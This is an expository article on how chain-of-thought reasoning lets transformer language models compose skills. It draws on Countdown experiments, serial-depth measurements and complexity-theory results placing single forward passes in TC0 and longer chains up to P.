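# Chain of thought as a way for language models to combine learned skills

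## Forward passes, written reasoning, and what it means to compose skills

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Almost every current model is a transformer, a neural network made of a stack of layers. Chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes and then reads back before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that had to answer immediately gave 27. When the prompt included a worked example to imitate, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

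The difficulty is in chaining the two sums, since each is easy by itself. This raises two questions. How much more can a model do when it writes out its steps? And when it writes thousands of tokens on a hard problem, is it putting known steps in a new order, trying alternatives until one works, or doing something in between?

### How a transformer produces a token

In the procedure that Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, the model first turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token's identity and position. The vectors then pass through the layers in order. At every position, each layer first uses attention to bring in information from other positions. It scores how relevant each one is, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of what those positions hold. A feed-forward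 step then transforms each position's vector separately. In a model that generates text, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

After the last layer, the vector at the final position gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks one. This single run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it yields one token. The program appends the token to the input and runs the next pass on the longer text. If $F(w)$ is the token that the model produces after text $w$, the text after $i$ passes is

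$$F^0(w) = w, \qquad F^i(w) = F^{i-1}(w) \cdot F(F^{i-1}(w)),$$

where the dot means joining one piece of text to another. The weights stay the same from pass to pass. Only the text grows.

The number of layers is fixed too. A longer prompt gives each layer more positions to process in parallel but adds no layers, and the model has the same number of layers for a hard question as for an easy one before it must produce the next token. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) argued in *Show Your Work* that this limit was at least partly why language models struggled with long addition and with predicting a program's output.

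### Serial depth and the written token

Serial depth is the number of operations that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions in total but has a serial depth of only three, because the numbers can be added in four simultaneous pairs, then the four sums in two pairs, then the last two sums together. There is no obvious similar shortcut for following a chain of eight references, where each entry names the next one to look up.

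A forward pass can do an enormous number of computations in parallel but only a limited number in series. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measured this limit by breaking the pass into simple operations on at most two numbers and finding the longest path through them. The length of this path, or depth, grows as $L(\log T + \log D)$ for $L$ layers, vectors of size $D$ and a text of $T$ tokens. They computed upper bounds of 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model from Google that they examined and 11,662 for the largest. These bounds count simple operations rather than steps of reasoning, and multiplying a vector by a matrix once takes a dozen or so in series because it involves long sums.

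Information in a transformer moves up through the layers and across to later positions, but never back down. Layer 21 at later positions can use what layer 20 computes at one position, but layer 1 can't use it at any position. The model therefore can't do any more work in that pass on a result that first appears in the top layer. If it writes the result down, the new token enters the next pass at the bottom, and every layer can use it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe chain of thought as the only way to get information from later layers to earlier ones. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) compare each intermediate token to a recurrent state, the running memory that a machine updates at each step. They prove, in terms of complexity classes, how much computational power that memory adds.

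Long addition shows the mechanism. To teach a model 29 + 57, Nye and colleagues wrote out the schoolbook procedure as training text: 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1; then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, carry 0; the answer is 86. When the model reaches the tens column it does not have to work out 9 + 7 again, because the carry is in the text and attention can fetch it. Writing also forces the intermediate state into a definite symbol, which the team expected to stop small errors from building up. (A wrong digit is just as definite, of course, and later steps will use it.)

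The content of a written token matters, not only the extra forward pass it provides, at least for models that haven't been trained to use filler tokens such as dots. Wei and colleagues prompted models to replace their reasoning with a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy was about the same as with no steps at all. The dots gave the models more passes but no intermediate results to use.

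By 2026, the phrase "a fixed number of layers" needs a qualification because some models are looped transformers, which send the output of a block of layers back through the same block before producing a token. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, describes how Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, giving it the depth of 44 layers with the weights of 22. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses loops in part of its network. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

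Text can add far more depth than a factor of two, since a chain of a thousand tokens runs a thousand passes in sequence. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that the depth of a pass in openly released models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly, while developers have obtained more depth by having models write more. Designs that feed a whole internal vector from one token to the next, bypassing text, would break this pattern because their hidden depth grows with every such step.

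### Skills, composition and training

An atomic skill is an operation that a model can already perform reliably in one step, such as one addition or one string transformation. Composition means using the output of one skill as the input of another, as in $f(g(x))$. Which skills are atomic depends on the model. A large model may multiply two three-digit numbers in one step, while a small one may need to write out many steps.

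*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) treats a single use of +, −, × or ÷ as the atomic skill and represents an expression as a tree of these operations. The shape of the tree matters as well as its size. Both $(A+B)\times(C+D)$ and $A/(B-C/D)$ use three operations, but the two additions in the first do not depend on each other, so its serial depth is two. In the second, each operation after $C/D$ needs the result of the previous one, so the depth is three.

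Models learn skills and combinations of skills in pre-training, from large amounts of text, and then in two main kinds of further training. One kind, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example solutions. It adjusts the weights so that each token of an example becomes more probable after the text before it.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times without any solutions to copy. An automatic checker tests whether each final answer is correct, and training makes the attempts that reached correct answers more likely. The base model is the model before this training.

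Papers often report results as pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ sampled attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@32 of about 81%, since $1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81$. Training can thus raise pass@1 a great deal by making the model reliably produce solutions that the base model already produced occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether training also adds new skills.

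Language models were writing out intermediate steps well before any were trained to do so at length. Nye and colleagues introduced the "scratchpad" in late 2021, mostly by fine-tuning models on worked steps. In January 2022 Wei and colleagues showed that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough, without training, if the model had around 100 billion parameters. Prompting a model to think step by step, without examples, followed in May 2022. Reasoning models are trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024, and Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, saw it as an extension of the step-by-step prompting technique. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong US high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o,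 according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own training method in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It raised a base model's score on the same exam from 15.6% to 77.9% by rewarding correct answers and proper format, without using worked solutions.

### The Countdown game

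Countdown is a number game that researchers like because it separates skills from search. The player gets a few numbers and has to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once.

Suppose a solver has to make 28 from 3, 4 and 10. It might start with 10 × 3 = 30, which is close to 28. That leaves 30 and 4, which make 34, 26, 120 or 7.5, so this start fails. Starting with 10 × 4 = 40 also fails, because 40 and 3 make 43, 37, 120 or about 13.3. Starting with 10 − 3 = 7 leaves 7 and 4, and 7 × 4 = 28.

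Every line of that is arithmetic the solver already knew. The solution, (10 − 3) × 4, composes two atomic skills, with the multiplication using the output of the subtraction. But the solver also had to search for which numbers to subtract, and it tried and abandoned two branches along the way. The number of possible paths grows quickly. Three numbers offer 3 pairs and 4 operations, so there are 12 first moves, each with 4 possible second moves, for a total of 48 paths. Four numbers give 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths, the figure that Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) use in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, and by the same count five give 46,080.

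A practised solver may skip all this by noticing that 28 is 4 × 7, that 4 is already available, and that 10 − 3 makes the 7. Of the twelve possible first moves, 10 − 3 is the only one that leaves two numbers that both divide 28. Looking for factors is a skill for choosing steps, and Park and colleagues count it among the abilities that a Countdown solver has to combine with arithmetic. The practised solver would write only two lines, and so would someone who had memorised the puzzle or made a lucky guess.

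A written search is longer and clumsier. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. The trace begins with 2 × 5 = 10, but the 3 must still be used, and neither 3 + 10 nor 10 − 3 equals 10. It returns to the start, fails with 2 × 3 = 6, returns again, and succeeds with 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10. The failed attempts stay in the text, where later forward passes can attend to them.

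### Three readings of a long trace

A reasoning trace is the whole chain of thought a model produces on one problem. On the recombination reading, the model solves a new problem by putting known skills in a new order in its trace, without trying and rejecting alternatives. Park and colleagues found behaviour consistent with this when they removed every puzzle with the pattern A/B + C or any of its four-number extensions from a model's reinforcement learning. The model still learned to solve such puzzles. The base model could already write expressions of that form but very rarely used them on puzzles that needed them, which suggests training mostly taught it when to use the pattern.

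One view treats chain of thought as search, in which the model generates alternatives, judges them, and abandons or extends them until one succeeds. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) list the parts of such a search: a current state, moves to new states, a check against the goal, backtracking to an earlier state, and perhaps a heuristic for estimating how promising a state is. They trained one small model on clean Countdown solutions and another on full search logs, including dead ends. On problems with new sets of numbers, the model trained on logs solved 51% and the model trained on clean solutions solved 26%, even though only about 57% of the logs reached the target.

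The third reading is that the model has learned a policy for choosing which known step to try next, given the problem and what has failed so far. It can still go wrong and turn back, but less often than blind search would. Qin and colleagues found evidence for this in a model trained only on correct solutions. It solved most Countdown problems in fewer than ten attempts, far fewer than the systematic search that generated its training data. With equal compute, it also beat a model that wrote out its search. This seems to conflict with what Gandhi and colleagues found, but the set-ups differ. Qin's team let the solutions-only model sample many answers and counted a problem as solved if any was right, so sampling did some of the search that would otherwise have been in the trace.

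The readings make different predictions:

| | Recombination | Search | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel problems | Solvable if the model has every part; not if a part is missing | Solvable if some path fits the token budget; cost climbs steeply with the number of options | Quick if they resemble the training problems; otherwise slow, or a failure |
| Failed attempts | Rare, and mostly slips in carrying out a step | Common, and more so as options multiply | Few on familiar problems, and fewer with practice |
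| More tokens | Help until there is room for all the steps, then stop helping | Keep helping, with shrinking returns | Help mainly on unfamiliar problems |

A learned policy whose first choice is always right leaves a trace that looks like pure recombination, and a policy with no preferences is blind search. Counting the wrong branches before the right one, and tracking how that count changes with practice or on unfamiliar problems, is therefore more informative than checking only whether a wrong branch occurred.

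Token counts are harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rises with the time it spends thinking and that o1 learns to try a different approach when the current one fails. These findings fit search and a learned policy about equally well. Raschka notes that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, needs 80% more tokens than the larger Sol for similar performance, and thinks that stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. A better policy would have that effect, but a larger model may also get more done in each pass, which would shorten the trace even if the policy had not improved.

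A clean trace also doesn't prove that the model evaluated no alternatives. Qin and colleagues trained another Countdown model on search logs with one intermediate step removed, because they suspected it could look one step ahead without writing. It performed about as well as the model trained only on solutions, and better than the one that wrote out every search step.

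## Proofs that written steps extend what a transformer can compute

Expressivity is what a model could compute with the best possible weights, whether or not training finds them. Researchers study it with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time, memory or serial depth they require as inputs grow. Theorists have proved that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC0. They have also proved that with enough written steps it can solve any problem that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. They have only partly proved that the second set of problems is larger than the first.

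### What fits in one forward pass

A circuit is a network of gates without loops, in which each gate reads some bits and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is its serial depth. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every input length $n$ takes a family of circuits, one for each length.

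TC0 is the set of yes-or-no problems that such a family can solve when its size grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^5$, and its depth stays constant. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, and a gate can read any number of bits.

Majority gates let a circuit count in a constant number of steps. To test whether at least 3 of 10 bits are 1, a circuit can feed them into a majority gate with 5 extra inputs that are always 1. A majority of 15 is 8, so the gate outputs 1 exactly when at least 3 of the original bits are 1. A row of such gates, one for each threshold, gives the exact count. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC0, and AC0 circuits provably can't decide whether most of their input bits are 1.

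Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how to show that a transformer's forward pass belongs in TC0 by building a circuit that imitates the pass piece by piece. This requires first fixing how many bits each number gets. The usual choice is log precision, a constant multiple of $\log_2 n$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens. For a million tokens, each number gets a small multiple of 20 bits, enough to identify a position or hold an average over all positions.

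The circuit can then easily imitate most of a layer, because each attention score involves only two vectors and the feed-forward step involves only one. The weighted average is harder because it adds up $n$ numbers from across the whole input. To compute this sum, the circuit uses its majority gates to count the ones in every binary column at the same time, then combines the column totals, all at constant depth. Each layer therefore needs only constant depth, and so does the full stack of $L$ layers, because $L$ is also a constant.

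TC0 is broad enough to include multiplication and division of long numbers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that transformers can compute everything in TC0 if the size of their vectors can grow polynomially with the length of the input. TC0 seems to exclude any long computation in which each step depends on the previous one and no shortcut exists.

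### Tracking five cups

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone repeatedly swaps two of them. Starting from ABCDE, swapping places 1 and 2 gives BACDE. Swapping places 2 and 3 then gives BCADE, swapping places 1 and 5 gives ECADB, and swapping places 3 and 4 gives ECDAB. The problem is to give the order after $n$ swaps.

Counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough to find the final row, because order matters. Making the first two swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE instead of BCADE. With only two cups, counting is enough, because the row depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. An argument from group theory shows that problems with three or four cups can also be solved with a fixed number of rounds of counting. Nobody knows such a method for five cups.

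The natural approach in one pass is to merge neighbouring pairs of swaps into single rearrangements, then merge those in pairs, and so on in rounds, like the sum of eight numbers in the previous section. Five cups have 120 possible rearrangements, so each merge is a lookup in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. A thousand swaps need 10 rounds and a million need 20. The number of rounds grows slowly, as $\log_2 n$, but the number of layers is fixed.

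The class NC1 consists of the problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve at depth proportional to $\log n$, and it contains all of TC0. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC1, because a constant-depth circuit can translate any NC1 problem into a sequence of cup moves. A constant-depth method for the cups would make TC0 and NC1 the same class. Complexity theorists widely believe that the two classes differ. If they do, no transformer of fixed depth and log precision can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass.

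If the model writes the row after every swap, it only has to combine the last row it wrote with the next swap in the input at each step. There are 120 possible rows and 10 possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case, however long the sequence is. But the chain must be as long as the sequence.

This is composition with no search in it at all. There's only one legal next row, and a correct trace never turns back.

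### How the number of steps matters

Merrill and Sabharwal classify transformers by how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input. Combining their results with those of Li and colleagues gives the following picture for log precision:

| Written steps | If $n$ is 1,000 | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | About 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
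| Proportional to $n$ | About 1,000 | Every finite automaton, including the cups; nothing that needs much more than quadratic time |
| A fixed power of $n$ | 1,000,000 for $n^2$ | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A chain of logarithmic length adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute, and Li and colleagues explain why. If the model writes $T$ one-bit tokens, there are only $2^T$ possible chains, and a circuit can check them all in parallel. For each candidate, it compares every token with the one the model would have written after the preceding tokens. These comparisons can also run in parallel, because the candidate is already complete. Exactly one candidate passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. When $T = c\log_2 n$, there are $n^c$ candidates, which is a polynomial number, so the circuit stays within TC0. Ten tokens give 1,024 candidates,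 but 1,000 tokens would give $2^{1000}$, which is too many for this method.

In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal gave a looser bound, placing logarithmic chains in L, the class of problems solvable with working memory proportional to $\log n$. This allowed for the possibility that such a chain could solve some problems beyond TC0, but they could not name a concrete reasoning problem where it would help. Li and colleagues proved the tighter bound for fixed-point numbers and left floating-point numbers open. The August 2026 survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta gives TC0 as the limit for log-precision transformers with ordinary softmax attention. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites the same limit and notes that researchers know few other lower bounds on chain length.

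A transformer can track the cups once its chain of thought can grow linearly with the input. The cup tracker is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time and changes state by a fixed table. It has 120 states. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a suitable transformer can run any finite automaton on $n$ symbols with $n + 1$ written steps, one for each state change and one for the final answer.

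With about $n^2$ steps, a transformer can use depth-first search to decide whether a route leads from one point of a directed network to another. The search follows a path until it gets stuck, then backs up to try the next. With a larger polynomial number of steps, a transformer can solve systems of linear equations. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for so many passes would probably be impractical.

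### Running a Turing machine in text

The result about P depends on a way to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a finite set of states, a tape divided into cells, and a head that sits on one cell. At each step it looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head, and the next state.

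The tape is the hard part to simulate because it can be far too long to fit in one of the transformer's vectors, and copying it out after every step would take a great many tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer instead writes one token per machine step, which records only the new state, the symbol written and the move. Each forward pass uses these tokens to reconstruct the one tape cell it needs, so the transformer never writes out the full tape.

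Suppose the head starts at cell 0. In step 1, the machine writes 1 and moves right. In step 2, at cell 1, it writes 0 and moves right. In step 3, at cell 2, it writes 1 and moves left. To carry out step 4, the model adds up the moves so far, +1 +1 −1, to get the head's position, cell 1. It then finds the most recent step at which the head was on cell 1, which is step 2, and reads the symbol written there, a 0. If the head had never been on that cell, the symbol would be blank. The input is on a separate tape, where the model looks up the symbol directly. The feed-forward part of the network then uses the state and the symbol to look up what to do next.

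Finding an earlier visit means matching two cell numbers, and attention makes this awkward because it computes averages rather than sums. The total of the moves comes out divided by the number of positions. Cell 3 is therefore stored as 3/10 at position 10 and as 3/20 at position 20, and the two don't match. Merrill and Sabharwal's solution, which they call the layer-norm hash, is to carry the fraction $1/i$ alongside and rescale both numbers together. The pairs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05) point in the same direction, so they become identical when scaled to length 1. In their notation,

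$$\phi(x, y) = \mathrm{layer\_norm}(x, y, -x, -y), \qquad \phi(x/i,\ 1/i) = \phi(x, 1),$$

and the product $\phi(q,1)\cdot\phi(k,1)$ equals 1 only if $q = k$. A head that attends to the highest product therefore finds the earlier steps at the same cell, and an extra term breaks ties in favour of the latest.

So $t$ steps of a Turing machine need $t$ written tokens, plus those that spell out the result. In the other direction, a Turing machine can imitate a transformer that writes $t$ tokens. It runs $n + t$ passes, each of which looks back over at most $n + t$ positions, at a small cost per position. Writing $\mathsf{CoT}(t)$ for the problems that transformers can solve with $t$ steps,

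$$\mathsf{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2),$$

where the tilde ignores logarithmic factors. If $t$ can be any polynomial, both ends are P, and the class in the middle must be P as well.

The construction uses a slightly idealised transformer. Its attention spreads evenly over the top-scoring positions and ignores the rest, a position can't attend to itself, and each layer can normalise a chosen part of a vector instead of the whole. Some of this idealisation now seems unnecessary. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that transformers with softmax attention, the kind used in practice, can also simulate any Turing machine if the chain's length is unlimited.

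### One token per gate

Li and colleagues instead have the model simulate a circuit. They order the gates so that each one comes after the gates it depends on, and the model writes out the gate values in that order as its chain of thought. To compute each value, attention retrieves the gate's inputs and the feed-forward part applies AND, OR or NOT. For example, a circuit might compute NOT $x_1$ and then the AND of that result with $x_2$. On the input $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$, the model writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate, which is the circuit's output.

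A chain of $T$ tokens can compute whatever a circuit of $T$ gates can, even if every gate depends on the one before it. The model writes down each gate's value and takes it as input on the next pass, so no single pass has to be as deep as the circuit. This construction stores the circuit's wiring diagram in the position encodings, the vectors that mark each token's place, and the diagram can differ for every input length. Merrill and Sabharwal use one fixed set of weights for all lengths, which is closer to how people use real models.

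Li and colleagues also prove that, for models with wide vectors and log precision, $T$ written steps are equivalent in power, up to constant factors, to a circuit with $T + 1$ gates, where each gate may be an entire TC0 computation. In the terms of the previous section, a forward pass can apply any one skill that TC0 contains, and each written token lets the model apply one more to the result. The theorem does not establish which skills a trained model has.

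The same team trained small transformers from scratch on four problems and varied the number of layers. One problem was adding numbers modulo 7, which parallel circuits can do at constant depth. The other three appear to be inherently serial: composing rearrangements of five objects, evaluating a circuit, and repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime. For example, repeatedly squaring 2 modulo 11 gives 4, 5, 3, 9, and there is no known way to find a much later value without computing the ones in between.

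Worked steps could help simply by giving the model more to learn from, so the team added a "hint" condition as a control. During training, the model in this condition had to predict all the intermediate results, one at each position of the input. It got the same information as the chain-of-thought models but could not read its own results back. On the three serial problems, chain of thought did much better than hints, especially with few layers. On five-object rearrangements, models without a chain of thought mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, the rate for guessing a number from 1 to 5. A single layer was enough for repeated squaring if the model wrote its steps. On modular addition, shallow models with hints did well at moderate lengths, as the theory would suggest, but chain of thought still did better on long inputs.

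This is good evidence for serial depth because of the hint control. But the networks were small and learned one problem at a time from unlimited synthetic data, with the correct chain supplied for every example.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) extends the theory from perfect solutions to accuracy. It defines a task's "ceiling" as the best accuracy any single pass can reach, which can be above zero even when the task is serial. In the cups example, the 120 possible arrangements split into two classes of 60, and every swap moves the row from one class to the other. A model that only counts swaps can therefore narrow the answer to 60 arrangements and guess right one time in 60.

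*Ceiling of a Task* proves that a shallow computation can't produce, even approximately, a chain that raises accuracy above the ceiling. If it could, a transformer could compute the whole chain and then the answer within a constant depth, exceeding the ceiling without writing anything. The useful tokens must therefore build on each other over a number of steps that grows with the input. Replacing them with filler or text that only restates the question lowers accuracy to the ceiling. In tests on problems like the cups, small transformers with a chain answered correctly at every length, and erasing the chain reduced their accuracy to chance. This was true with or without reinforcement learning in training.

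### How many steps composition needs

Merrill and Sabharwal show that $n$ steps are enough for the cups problem. It is harder to determine whether far fewer would suffice, because a proof that they don't must rule out every possible way of using the tokens.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou gave an early answer in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024). They considered a transformer with a single layer that has to apply functions one after another, as in looking up an entry in a table, then looking up the entry that it names, and so on. For tables of size $n$, they proved that the layer needs a number of written steps of at least the order of

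$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{Hdp}},$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step), $d$ is the length of the vectors and $p$ is the number of bits per number. The product $Hdp$ measures how much information one position can gather from the others in a layer. A wide layer can bring in a lot at once, so it needs fewer steps.

This bound is very weak at practical sizes. For a layer with 32 heads, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 16-bit precision, $Hdp$ is about 2.1 million. The formula then gives 0.7 for a table with a million entries, which is less than one step. The bound reaches ten steps only when the table has 210 million entries, far more than most models can read. The formula leaves out a constant, but the constant would have to be large to change this conclusion, and real models have dozens of layers rather than one. The theorem establishes that no fixed width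 removes the need for steps, but it can't be used to predict how many tokens a current model needs for an actual problem.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Bavandpour et al., 2025) gives lower bounds on chain length for a range of standard algorithmic problems. The bounds apply to transformers in which each head attends to a single position instead of averaging over many, and they match the lengths of the best known chains to within logarithmic factors. For example, determining whether a string contains an odd number of ones, a problem called parity, requires a chain that grows in proportion to the input.

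Parity is in TC0, so the circuit bound for averaging attention doesn't rule out a transformer solving it without written steps. The two results are consistent because they concern different kinds of attention, and a head that attends to only one position can't count. Real attention averages, but trained models don't necessarily use it to count exactly over long inputs, so it's unclear which idealisation better describes their behaviour.

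### One long chain against many short ones

Developers can use extra computation to generate a longer chain or to make more attempts. In *Let Me Think!* (2025), Mirtaheri and colleagues constructed problems about which points in a network are connected, and proved that matching one long chain on these problems takes exponentially many short ones.

The argument for logarithmic chains extends to majority voting. Suppose a model samples polynomially many chains of logarithmic length on the cup problem and takes a majority vote over the answers. A circuit can run all the samples in parallel and count the votes with one more majority gate. The samples are random, but a standard argument lets the circuit use one fixed set of random choices that works for every input of a given length. The whole procedure is therefore still in TC0, and voting can't solve the cup problem at every length unless TC0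 equals NC1, since extra samples don't add sequential steps to any chain.

The gap can get very large when the problem also involves choices, as in a maze. Suppose the route to the exit has 20 forks, and at each fork one branch goes on and the other is a dead end 10 steps long. A chain that can turn back wastes at most 20 steps per fork, 10 in and 10 out, and reaches the exit within about 420 steps. A chain with room for only 20 steps has to guess right at every fork, which happens once in $2^{20}$, or about a million, attempts. Repeated short attempts would therefore use about 21 million steps on average. The long chain needs far fewer because it keeps its progress after each fork, whereas each short attempt starts from the entrance.

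Repeated sampling can still beat one long chain, as it did in Qin and colleagues' Countdown comparison. A Countdown solution takes only a few operations, so a short attempt can fit all of it and has a fair chance of being right. Long chains have the advantage when the solution itself is long, or when an attempt makes partial progress that the next one could use.

Pass@k can hide the difference. A model that guesses where one particular cup ends up is right 20% of the time. Its pass@10 would be $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, without it tracking anything. A majority vote over the same guesses would stay near chance.

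### Which results rest on unproved assumptions

All the constructions are unconditional. Transformers of the stated kinds can run automata, circuits and Turing machines in text, whatever turns out to be true about complexity classes. The upper limits are unconditional too, including the one that puts a single log-precision pass inside TC0. What often depends on a conjecture is the claim that a problem lies outside a limit:

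| Claim about log-precision transformers | Assumption |
|---|---|
| One pass can't track five cups at every length | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| One pass, or a logarithmic chain, can't decide whether a directed network has a route between two points | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Polynomially many steps add any power at all | TC0 ≠ P |

NL is like L, except that the machine may guess, and it answers yes if some sequence of guesses leads to yes. The last assumption in the table is the safest because it holds if either of the other two does, since NC1 and NL both lie inside P.

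At constant precision, where the number of bits stays fixed however long the input gets, the proof needs no unproven assumption. Li and colleagues show that a transformer then stays inside AC0, whether it answers in a single pass or after a chain of logarithmic length. Parity is provably outside AC0, and a chain of linear length can compute it. Constant precision is realistic, since hardware uses a fixed number of bits, typically 16 or 32. But it is also restrictive, because on long enough inputs the model can't spread its attention evenly.

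The major unconditional result for several layers comes from *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* by Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), which proves that a text-generating transformer with $L$ layers can't apply $L$ functions in sequence unless its width grows as some fixed power of the input length. One more layer makes this task exponentially easier, and the paper also gives a task that chain of thought makes exponentially easier. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), the limiting quantity is again $Hdp$, the amount of information that can pass between positions.

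Chen, Peng and Wu could avoid the conjectures because each position in a text-generating model has access only to itself and earlier positions. The summaries at earlier positions must therefore be computed without information about what later positions will need, and the proof treats the layers as rounds of restricted communication. This restriction doesn't apply to a transformer in which every position has access to the whole input. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that a similar lower bound for that kind of transformer would imply new limits on constant-depth circuits, which would itself be a breakthrough.

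AI systems solved many open problems in complexity theory in 2026, so one of these assumptions could easily have been proved or disproved. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as unknown, which means that TC0 ≠ NC1 was also unproved. In October, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results. Aaronson (2026) discusses some of them in *Podcast about the Topic*, including a proof that L = BPL, meaning that random choices give a machine with logarithmic memory no extra power. But P ≠ NP is not among the results, and Aaronson mentions no separation of TC0 from NC1.

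In November, ECCC (2026), an online archive of complexity-theory reports, posted a proof by William Hoza that NL = UL, where UL is the version of NL in which at most one sequence of guesses may succeed. The proof relates two classes above TC0 but doesn't separate either class from TC0. The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, which concerns computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. This result doesn't automatically give P ≠ NP (Root.cz, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, 2026), and it doesn't give TC0 ≠ NC1 either.

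According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication also contains a lower bound for general circuits. Deciding whether a list contains a duplicate takes at least $n(\log n)^a$ gates, for some positive constant $a$. Earlier bounds for comparable problems were only linear. The new bound can't separate TC0 from a larger class, because a constant-depth circuit can find duplicates by comparing every pair at once.

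The standard lower bound for constant-depth majority circuits, from 1997, is that parity needs about $n^{1 + c^{-d}}$ wires at depth $d$, with $c$ around 2.41. At depth 10 the exponent is 1.00015, so for a million inputs the bound is about 0.2% above a million wires. A modest improvement might be enough to separate TC0 from NC1, since TC0 ≠ NC1 would follow from a proof that evaluating Boolean formulas, an NC1 problem, needs $n^{1.01}$ wires at every constant depth. Whether TC0 equals NC1 appears to be open as of early December 2026.

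Theorists still expect TC0 and NC1 to differ, but some of their other expectations have recently proved wrong. In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about the difficulty of satisfying logical formulas. The same month, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, using a key idea from an Anthropic model, refuted two half-century-old conjectures about the speed of basic algorithms. In each case the new algorithm was only slightly faster than the supposed limit. It would be a much bigger surprise if NC1 collapsed into TC0. That would remove the theoretical argument that log-precision models need to write out the cups, but the unconditional results would still hold.

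### Ideal weights and growing inputs

The separations concern inputs that grow without limit. The merging method for the cups needs $\log_2 n$ rounds. If each layer could carry out one round, a model with 40 layers could track $2^{40}$ swaps, about a trillion, without writing any steps. The theorem would still be true, since the model would fail at some greater length, but no user would ever reach that length. So when a model with dozens of layers fails on 50 swaps in one pass, TC0 can't be the whole explanation. Most likely, training didn't find the merging method, or the model used its layers for other computations.

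The upper limits apply to trained models, at least insofar as the idealised transformer resembles the real one, because training can't find weights that solve a problem if no such weights exist. The constructions don't guarantee that training will find the weights they describe. Merrill and Sabharwal say explicitly that theirs don't show that a transformer can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. Learnability has a separate theory.

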